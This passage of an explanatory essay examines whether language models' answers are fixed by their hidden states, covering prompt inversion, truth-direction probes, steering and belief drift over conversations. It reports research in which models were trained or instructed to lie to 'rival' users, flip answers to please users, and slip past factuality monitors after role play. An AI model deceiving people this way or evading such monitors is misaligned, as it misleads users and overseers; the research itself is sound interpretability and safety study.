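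*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the result from the last hidden state to the output probabilities. Softmax discards some information, because adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even so, the chance that two different prompts produce the same output probabilities is zero. In exact arithmetic, the full list of next-token probabilities would therefore be enough to identify the prompt.

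### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two other large text collections and Python code, and compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last.

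Random prompts might be too different to collide, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn, and compared the resulting states. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. This is still a tiny part of the possibilities, since single-token prompts alone form over 34 billion pairs with Gemma's vocabulary.

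If every prompt has its own state, someone who knows the weights should be able to work back from the states to the text. The researchers wrote a program, SIPIT, that does this one token at a time. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state. It then keeps that token and moves to the second position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the state at every position in one layer. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but the researchers leave recovering the text from it efficiently to future work.

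In an independent test, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search method on 10-token prompts. They recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with their standard settings, and 97.5% with more search steps and more candidates to check. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. When they ran the released SIPIT code on 100 prompts, it recovered all of them. The errors thus came from the search method and are not evidence that two prompts share a state.

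A more serious qualification is that the theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the version of the theorem proved there does not cover clipping, which caps the size of weights or updates, or training at low precision. Developers commonly use such techniques, so the evidence for many actual models comes more from tests than from the proof. In von Strauss's tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, no prompts collided at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a few collided with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights still leaves many possible values for a state, whereas rounding the activations directly reduces the number of possible states.

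In real models that accept long prompts, some different prompts must produce the same last hidden state, because there are more possible prompts than possible states. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts are about 3,900 tokens long. Almost all of these prompts would be meaningless strings, and a random search would be very unlikely to find a colliding pair.

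The complete internal state includes the vectors that the network first looks up for the prompt's tokens. If every token has its own vector, different prompts always have different complete states, and showing this requires no theorem about training.

### Why the claim is almost empty

In Gemma 3, the number of times the letter "e" occurs in the prompt supervenes on the complete internal state, because two occasions with the same state have the same prompt and therefore the same number of e's. The same argument works for any function of the prompt, such as whether it has an odd number of words, whether it mentions Paris or, given the facts about the world, whether the sentence in it is true. It also works for the model's answer at temperature zero, provided the server always does its arithmetic in the same way.

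The argument applies equally to an untrained network, which nobody would say represents truth. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem covers the random weights a network has before training, so an untrained network's states also fix whether each statement it processes is true.

The same difficulty arises with much smaller networks in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Its experiments compared how much information networks preserved when converting 3 × 3 patches of black or white pixels into lists of real numbers. In exact arithmetic, each patch gets its own list, so the usual measure would show that every network preserved everything. The comparison therefore used noisy outputs, in which two different patches could be hard to tell apart.

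A counterexample pair cannot be found either. Different prompts never produce the same complete state, so only repeated runs of the same prompt can match. A thousand repeats with the same probabilities show only that the program is consistent. An auditor cannot learn from them whether the model will answer the same way in a new conversation, because the state will be different.

The claim still implies that an earlier conversation, for example, cannot affect the probabilities unless it changes the activations or the weights. Nikolaou and colleagues also argue that if a probe cannot find some property of the prompt, this is not because the information is missing from the hidden states. That is correct, but it also makes a probe's success weaker evidence that the model has computed the property, since a sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the text from the hidden states and compute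 the property itself.

A more informative claim must compare internal states in a way that allows different prompts to match. An investigator can compare a single feature, such as the factual-accuracy reading, instead of the complete state, since many prompts may share nearly the same reading. Or they can compare complete states but require similarity instead of an exact match.

### Similar states, similar answers

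The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a similarity-based form of supervenience. In its weak version, any two individuals in the same world that are "not largely different" in their B-properties are also not largely different in their A-properties. The strong version also compares individuals in different worlds. For a language model, the weak version becomes:

- Within any one setting, occasions whose states are not largely different have reports that are not largely different.

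To test whether similar internal states produce similar reports, an investigator has to choose how to measure the distance between states and the difference between reports, and set a limit for each. The claim might then be that if two states are within 0.1 of each other, their probabilities of "Yes" are within 0.05. One pair of states 0.08 apart, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, would refute it. The two states can come from different prompts, so researchers have many pairs to examine.

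This claim can also distinguish the reported belief from the number of e's in the question. Two paraphrases of the vacuum question might have similar states and similar answers even if one has three e's and the other nine. The count would then fail the similarity-based test, although it passes the exact one.

Neither form implies the other. Exact supervenience allows a tiny change in the state to reverse the answer. The similarity-based form rules out large differences in the answer between close states but allows small differences even between identical states.

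For the last hidden state of the two-number model, the result depends on whether the report property is the probability of "Yes" or the chosen word. With a state (a, b), the probability of "Yes" rises with the gap a − b, by at most a quarter of the increase in the gap. At temperature zero, the chosen word switches as soon as the gap changes sign.

| Last hidden state | P(Yes) | Word chosen at temperature zero |
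|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1.00) | 0.5025 | Yes |
| (1.00, 1.01) | 0.4975 | No |

These two states are about 0.014 apart. Their probabilities differ by only 0.005, but their words are opposite. The pair is compatible with the similarity-based claim about probabilities, but if the limit for the states is 0.014 or more, it refutes the claim about words.

Khatri's results show the same thing in real models. Rounding moved the states by about 1%, yet the most probable token changed in 2.1% of cases. That figure does not estimate how often a reported belief changes, because the models were continuing film reviews and text messages, and a change from "No" to "Not" would count even if the meaning stayed the same. It is not an upper limit either, because rounding pushes the state in no consistent direction. Steering by the same distance in a direction chosen to favour "Yes" might change more answers.

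The same rounding affected probes less than it affected the model's next token. The probes classified reviews as positive or negative and messages as spam or not. When only the batch size changed in bfloat16, 0.14% of their classifications at the prompt changed, about a fifteenth of the rate for the next token. Khatri attributes the difference to margins. A probe chooses between two well-separated classes, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have almost equal scores.

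The choice of distance also matters. Ordinary distance counts a change in every direction of the state equally, but some directions affect the output much more than others. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes the state's role in prediction using Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a small change in each direction. If an investigator used Fisher information to define distance, so that two states were close only if they gave similar probabilities, the claim that similar states give similar probabilities would be true by definition. To test that claim, the investigator has to measure similarity between states without using the outputs they lead to.

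A yes/no answer has to switch somewhere, so a realistic claim about words should exclude near-ties. In the two-number model, a probability of at least 0.9 for "Yes" requires a gap of at least 2.2 between the two numbers. If each number then changes by less than 1, the gap stays positive and the answer is still "Yes".

A similar calculation works for the last step of a real model. If z is the rescaled last hidden state and W_i and W_j are the output weights for two tokens, the difference between their scores is (W_i − W_j) · z. Moving z by a distance d changes this difference by at most d times the length of W_i − W_j. The highest-scoring token stays highest if its lead over each other token is larger than this bound for that pair.

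Earlier layers have no such simple formula, because a change there passes through many more steps before it reaches the output. Researchers have to compare the model's answers to different prompts that produce similar states. If two prompts produce states within the chosen limit, but the model gives "Yes" a probability above 0.9 for one and "No" a probability above 0.9 for the other, the claim fails even with near-ties excluded.

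## Do internal representations of truth keep their meaning across a conversation?

A claim about a single feature is easier to test than one about the complete internal state, because different prompts can share the same value of that feature. The feature closest to reported belief is a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true statements score higher than false ones. Truth directions often separate true statements from false ones well on short prompts. But over a longer conversation, the same direction can start to score false answers above true ones, and in the best-studied cases the model's answers change too.

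### The first truth directions

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They completed each yes/no question with both answers and recorded a hidden state for each version. They then subtracted the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the answer word. The probe turned each state into a probability that the completed statement was true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimised

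[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 make the second term 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 make it 0.25. This method, contrast-consistent search, separates the two answers but doesn't identify which side is "true", so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

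Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. The researchers also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that a truth direction might still track the facts when the context makes a model's answers less accurate.

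Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used statements about cities, numbers and translations, each labelled true or false. They averaged the hidden states of the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and took the vector between the two averages as the truth direction. In Meta's LLaMA-2 models, a direction found on one set of statements often separated true from false statements in another set too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, however, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements separated in opposite directions, so the true statements of one type lay on the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both types separated in the same direction.

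Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, such as a close association between two words, could cause these reversals. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated both in "The city of Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" could therefore learn to detect the association instead of truth, and its accuracy on similar sentences would not reveal the mistake.

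*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why a program trained to continue text would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A one-layer model trained on artificial data with this pattern learned to separate the two because doing so helped it predict later tokens. Since a direction learned this way serves to predict text, it might well follow the context when the context departs from the facts.

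### Transfer to other statements

Studies of truth directions often report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every pair correctly, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means it ranks every pair backwards.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They set a lenient threshold for success, any AUROC above 0.5. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Different types of probe gave similar results in the more capable models, so the researchers attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than the probes, and suggest that those models may have no consistent truth direction.

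Their probes also transferred from plain statements to question answering. Each multiple-choice question came after five worked examples, and the results were almost the same whether all five had correct answers or three had wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55.29% of trivia questions correctly. The probe classed about 80% of all the model's answers as true, and 64.06% of those were correct.

Bao and colleagues also retrained the same probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The untrained network's states still contained enough information to determine whether each statement was true, but simple probes could not extract it. Training therefore made truth easy to read from the model's states.

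*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of probes on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes that recognise only "true" and "false" transferred poorly from one subject to another. They also often confidently assigned one of these labels to statements about invented places that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Separately trained directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. A low score for truth may therefore mean that the model has no information about the statement, not that it represents the statement as false.

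How well a truth probe generalizes also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, it worked on both kinds. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found.

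A model may have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of truth fails on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes transferred well among these, but AUROC fell to about 0.55 on answers the model had changed to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, including those answers. The relation between directions also differed between versions of a model. In the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on answers changed to please a user, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

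### Gemma 3 before and after a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tracked a single direction through whole conversations, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They found the direction using generic questions, such as the one about sound in a vacuum. They then tested it on other generic questions and on questions related to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

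They summarised the probe's readings with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

with the sum running over all the questions in a set. If the factual answer scores 2 and the other −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers above the right ones.

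One of the two main conversations, which came from earlier research, was about a model's own consciousness. In the other, a role play, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had produced neither conversation. The researchers gave it the transcripts as though it had, then asked their questions. The margin for generic questions stayed positive throughout, but the margin for questions on the topic of each conversation became negative. Lampinen and colleagues also report the accuracy of the model's answers:

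| Questions | Empty prompt | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness questions are the weaker evidence, because philosophers could dispute which answers are factual. There may also be few of them. These percentages could come from as few as 22 questions, in which case the model went from 19 correct answers to 8. The model got every question wrong in the chakras conversation, which the researchers chose because its questions should be less ambiguous.

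The margin for the topic questions flipped in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost the same, instead of replaying somebody else's words. In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. This moved the margin a long way back towards the factual answers, but not all the way.

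Stories had much less effect than conversations. After Gemma appeared to write a story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings barely changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. Unusual content alone was therefore not enough to produce the large shifts, which occurred when the transcript gave the model a role to play.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of long contexts. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result. That model answered 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, which is about chance, so the researchers had no reliable baseline for measuring change on those questions.

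They also ran contrast-consistent search 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After the long conversations, these probes were often at or below chance on the topic questions, and many did badly even on generic ones. Burns and colleagues had seen stability after a few wrong answers, but it did not extend to these conversations.

### Opposite day as a control

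With an empty prompt, the factual answer is usually also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on such prompts could have learned either. The two differ in the opposite-day script, where the user asks for false answers. On generic questions, the probe's margin fell after this instruction and became negative after the examples, as the model's answers also reversed.

The researchers therefore trained another probe on generic questions from both situations, always labelling answers as true or false according to the facts. To classify them correctly, the probe needed a direction that tracked the facts even when the model's answers inverted. The main results for the consciousness and chakras conversations come from this probe, which makes them more surprising, although the probe trained only on empty prompts gave similar results.

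| Situation | Most of the model's answers | Probe trained on empty prompts favours | Probe trained with opposite day favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts, empty prompt | Right | Right answers | Right answers |
| General facts, opposite day | Wrong | Wrong answers | Right answers |
| General facts, after the chakras conversation | Right | Right answers | Right answers |
| Chakra questions, after the chakras conversation | Wrong | Wrong answers | Wrong answers |

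The probe trained on empty prompts changes with the model's answers in every row. The probe trained with opposite-day examples follows the facts in the first three rows but not in the fourth, so it doesn't consistently track either the facts or the answers.

### Covariation and constant meaning

In the flips after the two conversations, both the reading and the answer changed, so they are not counterexample pairs. Such flips are expected if the reading determines the answer, but they do not establish that it does. The margin sums the scores for a whole set of questions, so it could hide individual questions on which the answer changed but the reading did not.

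Opposite day is more of a problem for the claim that the reading determines the answer when the reading comes from the probe trained to ignore the script. That probe favours the factual answer both before and after the script, while the model usually switches to the false one. If a question had the same reading both times but the model's answer changed, it would give a counterexample pair. But the researchers designed the probe to behave this way, so such pairs would show only that the model has at least one direction whose reading does not determine its answers. Studies of role play and deception look for the same mismatch between reading and answer with probes that were not trained to produce it.

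In the conversations, the reading and the answers covaried, meaning they changed together, but the interpretation of the direction as "factual" failed. A reading has constant meaning if it corresponds to the same property in every context, for example if the higher-scoring answer is always the factually correct one. Supervenience requires a fixed link between the reading and the report. A truth monitor needs a link between the reading and the facts, which supervenience does not require.

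The difference would matter to a developer whose monitor interrupts a model whenever its answer has a low factuality score. After the chakras conversation, the monitor would tend to interrupt true answers about chakras and let false ones through. The same scores could still help the developer predict what the model would say.

The direction might have a constant meaning other than truth. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, so a high score might mean that an answer suits that role. This would explain why the readings swung during the argument and changed little after the stories. It fits opposite day less well, because the probe trained with that script does not follow the role's reversed answers. One could reply that the character is only playing a game and does not stand by those answers, but the experiments do not test this interpretation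 of the direction separately.

The evidence also comes from a small number of conversations, partly because each one needs its own set of questions. The probe reads the model's internal states after the answer word is in place, and these may differ from the states that lead the model to choose an answer. Asking the question might also change the role the model is playing.

### Whether the truth moved to another direction

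When a probe's readings flip, the model may have begun to represent false answers as true, or it may still represent the truth along a direction that the probe does not measure. The same probe still ranked answers to the generic questions correctly after the same conversation, which is evidence against the representation having moved for every topic. It could have moved only for the topic of the conversation. To check this, researchers would need to train new probes on activations from within the conversation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a linear probe may still recover the truth after an existing one has failed.

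*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measures how a model's truth directions change when a prompt includes a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. For each statement, the researchers told the model either to support it or to refute it, and recorded the hidden state just before its reply. They obtained a truth direction by subtracting the state for the false reply from the state for the true one. They did this with and without the passage, then calculated the angle between the two directions. An angle of 0° would mean that the passage left the direction unchanged, and 90° would mean that the two directions had nothing in common.

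In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the average angle between the directions measured with and without context was close to 90° in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones, but never reached zero. It was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. The two prompts for each statement also differ in which reply they request, so the angles do not measure truth alone. Still, they suggest that the two directions are unlikely to match exactly, even in the layers where they are closest.

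### The same steering vector with opposite effects

Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma during the two conversations, using a different direction. They found this direction from hidden states just before the answer, and it predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" or "No". With an empty prompt, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "No" more likely. On the consciousness questions, its effect was similar before and after the conversation.

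This is compatible with the claim that the complete state fixes the probabilities. If f(h) is the probability of "Yes" given a hidden state h, with the rest of the computation included in f, adding a vector v changes that probability by f(h + v) − f(h). The later layers are not linear and use information from earlier positions, so the same v can raise the probability in one context and lower it in another. A researcher who tests a steering vector only on short prompts cannot assume that it will have the same effect later in a conversation. This direction came from different positions in the text than the factuality readings described above, so the result also does not show whether those readings cause the answers.

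Steering can also improve accuracy without making answers much more stable. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma 3 along a direction for truthfulness raised the accuracy of both its first and second answers, but did little to stop the model from changing an answer when a user challenged it. Steering along another direction, trained to detect this kind of deference, was much more effective at preventing changes from right to wrong.

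### Changes in other models' stated beliefs

Commercial models also change their answers as a conversation gets longer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task, and then asked again. Some models debated another model, or another model tried to persuade them, for up to ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on requests that raised safety concerns. Others read long texts by political and historical figures, or did research online, before answering political questions. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed.

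| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The models also did tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. These choices changed too, though not always at the same rate as stated positions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions after debate but 40.6% of its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its positions and 40.0% of its actions. During persuasion, stated positions shifted in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

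These results show that reported beliefs can change substantially while the weights stay fixed, even without a script as artificial as opposite day. Geng and colleagues measured only answers and actions and left internal representations to future work, so their results do not show whether a truth direction also moved. Most of their questions also have no agreed factual answer, so a margin score like the one for Gemma would need a different standard of correctness.

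### Interpretability tools and change over time

A probe is one way to find a feature. Sparse autoencoders find many at once by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to give each entry a label, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this method neglects how activations change over the course of a text. In simplified form, a sparse autoencoder minimises

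Σ_t [‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

where x_t is the activation vector at position t, D is the dictionary, and z_t lists how strongly each entry is active. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations. R penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Every term involves only one position. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the features at different positions are independent, and that the number of features a model needs stays about the same throughout a text.

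In real models, however, the researchers found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text. The activations at 500 earlier positions could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Their alternative to existing sparse autoencoders, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier text and a new part. The predictable part showed the boundaries between events in stories, which were hard to find with existing sparse autoencoders.

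This statistical argument does not by itself show that any feature changes its meaning as the factuality direction did, because a feature could be highly predictable from earlier text and still keep the same meaning throughout. The argument is relevant because a sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary at every position, and researchers usually give each entry one label for the whole text. Lampinen and colleagues' results give them reason to check that label at several points in a conversation, using questions on the topic as well as generic ones. In Gemma, the generic questions alone would have suggested that nothing had changed.

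## Can the answer change while the represented truth stays the same?

In Gemma's conversations about consciousness and chakras, the truth readings and the answers changed together. Researchers have trained other models to answer differently depending on who is asking, and in those models the answer might change while the reading stays the same. They have also looked for this mismatch in models that play historical figures.

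### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo built a game of this kind in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 preprint. The prompt includes a secret bit, 0 or 1, in a sentence such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays perfectly tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

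Suppose a perfect player has a feature that represents the bit, and that this feature has the same value whoever is asking. Only four things can then happen:

| Represented bit | Audience | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ally | 0 |
| 1 | Ally | 1 |
| 0 | Rival | 1 |
| 1 | Rival | 0 |

When the represented bit is 1, a model always answers 1 to an ally and 0 to a rival. If each audience is a separate setting, the answer weakly supervenes on the bit, because within each setting the same bit always gets the same answer. Strong supervenience fails because the same bit gets different answers in the two settings.

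Adding the audience to the base restores strong supervenience. If b is the bit, and r is 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival, then

answer = b + r − 2br

This formula gives the right answer for both audiences. An auditor can also test it by comparing conversations that have the same bit and the same audience, of which there are many. Complete internal states almost never match between two prompts, so they allowed few such comparisons.

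Because of the product br, no linear classifier can predict the answer from b and r alone. Such a classifier would answer 1 exactly when w₁b + w₂r + c > 0, for fixed numbers w₁, w₂ and c. The two rows with the answer 1 require w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2c must be positive. The two rows with the answer 0 require c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, so the same sum cannot be positive. The base fixes the answer in all four rows, but a linear classifier gets at most three right. If a linear probe fails to predict a model's answers from a set of features, those features may still determine the answers.

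### What a probe learns from ally trials

In a real model, researchers first have to find a feature that represents the bit. They could train a probe on the ally trials, where the model answers truthfully, but on every such trial the true bit equals the answer that the game prescribes. Labeling the trials with the true bit or with the prescribed answer therefore gives the same labels and the same probe, so researchers can't use the ally trials to determine which of the two the probe reads.

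The two interpretations make opposite predictions on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the reverse of the bit. AUROC here measures how well the probe ranks trials with a bit of 1 above trials with a bit of 0. Suppose two rival trials with a bit of 1 score −2 and −1, and two with a bit of 0 score 1 and 2. The probe then has an AUROC of 0 as a detector of the bit and 1 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs always sum to 1 on rival trials, because whenever the probe ranks a pair correctly for one label, it ranks that pair wrongly for the other.

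Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. The model gained 1 point for answering an ally truthfully and lost 1 for answering falsely. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for answering falsely and lost 2 for answering truthfully. After training, the model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs, so they ranked nearly every pair backwards. Probes fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

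The table adds results for other models, including one that only received an instruction to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe fitted on ally trials | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
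| Llama-3.1-8B, another training run | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Probes fitted on both audiences could still easily recover the true bit from the same activations, so the figure of 0.006 doesn't show that training had taught Gemma to hide the truth or to stop representing it. Even the ally-fitted probes ranked the rival trials correctly in Gemma's earlier layers, and their readings reversed only in later layers.

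The last two models in the table give every rival the same answer, so they seem to deceive rivals about half the time. This Llama model always reports 1 to rivals, which is false whenever the bit is 0. Weak supervenience still holds when each audience counts as a setting, because the answers to rivals never differ. Strong supervenience fails only when the bit is 0, because the model truthfully reports a bit of 1 to both audiences. An auditor who compared only cases where the bit is 1 would find no exceptions. The probes fitted on ally trials also ranked most rival trials correctly in these two models, so whether such a probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer outside its training data varies by model.

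### How far the experiment supports the ideal case

These results come from a single-author preprint, whose records do not include the exact number of test trials in each class. The probes fitted on both audiences had about 700 training examples, while the ally-fitted probes had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare the two with equal amounts of data. Fitting on both audiences also required correct labels for rival trials, which a developer who has not yet caught a model answering falsely would not have.

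A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of that sentence. Jayabahu tested this with prompts that made the model work out the bit. One gives the number of items in two queues and says that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted on both audiences did no better than guessing until after layer 16, then rose to an AUROC of 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not just reading a word copied from the prompt. But none of the models that had to infer the bit deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so failed.

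The experiment shows that a probe can recover the bit, but not that the model uses it. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma model along the recovered direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

An AUROC of 1.000 means that the probe ranks rival trials correctly among themselves, which is not enough to supply a counterexample pair. Suppose the readings for bits of 0 and 1 were 2 and 3 with an ally, but −3 and −2 with a rival. The AUROC would be 1 for each audience, yet no ally reading would equal a rival reading, so there would be no matching occasions to compare. This arrangement is unlikely, because the probe was fitted to separate the bits with one dividing line for both audiences, but ruling it out would require the results for new ally trials, which Jayabahu did not keep. If the line does work for both, an auditor could use a coarser base, the side of the line on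 which a reading falls. Ally and rival trials with the same bit would then match in the base and differ in the answer.

The choice of probe can also make settings look different when the model's representation may have changed little. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and scored each version with two probes, one fitted to ally trials under that wording and the other to ally trials under a reference wording. For one version, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. If a researcher fits a new probe in each setting, "the probe reading" refers to a different base each time, so comparing the readings does not test strong supervenience on any single feature.

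### Asking the model about its answer again

Researchers can also look for a mismatch without reading activations, by asking a model to assess its own answer. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each answer was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. The researchers converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A separate model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and the answer and flagged responses it judged deceptive.

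The defensibility and correctness ratings often diverged. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer that seemed honest. The model rated its deceptive answers 0.44 for defensibility and 0.07 for correctness. When the researchers also asked for maximum certainty, the defensibility rating rose to 0.85, while the correctness rating was 0.05. Whether the "reported belief" changed therefore depends on whether the report is the confidence with which the model presents the answer, which rose, or its rating of the answer's truth, which hardly changed.

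A low correctness rating might follow from the instruction to say something false. Asad and colleagues therefore gave the same model the question and its finished answer in a fresh context, without the original instruction or ratings. For answers to scenarios that pressured the model but did not ask for anything false, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash gave the flagged answers average correctness ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 and the other answers 0.77 to 0.81. On the same benchmarks, false answers that the model had given on instruction typically got somewhat higher ratings without the instruction, but still only 0.07 to 0.27.

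The low ratings in a fresh context count against the flagged answers being ordinary mistakes, since a model that had a fact wrong would probably rate its wrong answer highly there too. But the second rating is a separate report, produced with different activations. It shows that the same weights can produce a false answer in one context and a low rating of it in another, but it doesn't establish what the model represented while producing the false answer. The researchers also trained probes that could recognise deceptive responses from Qwen's activations, but found no evidence that this signal was active while the model was generating them.

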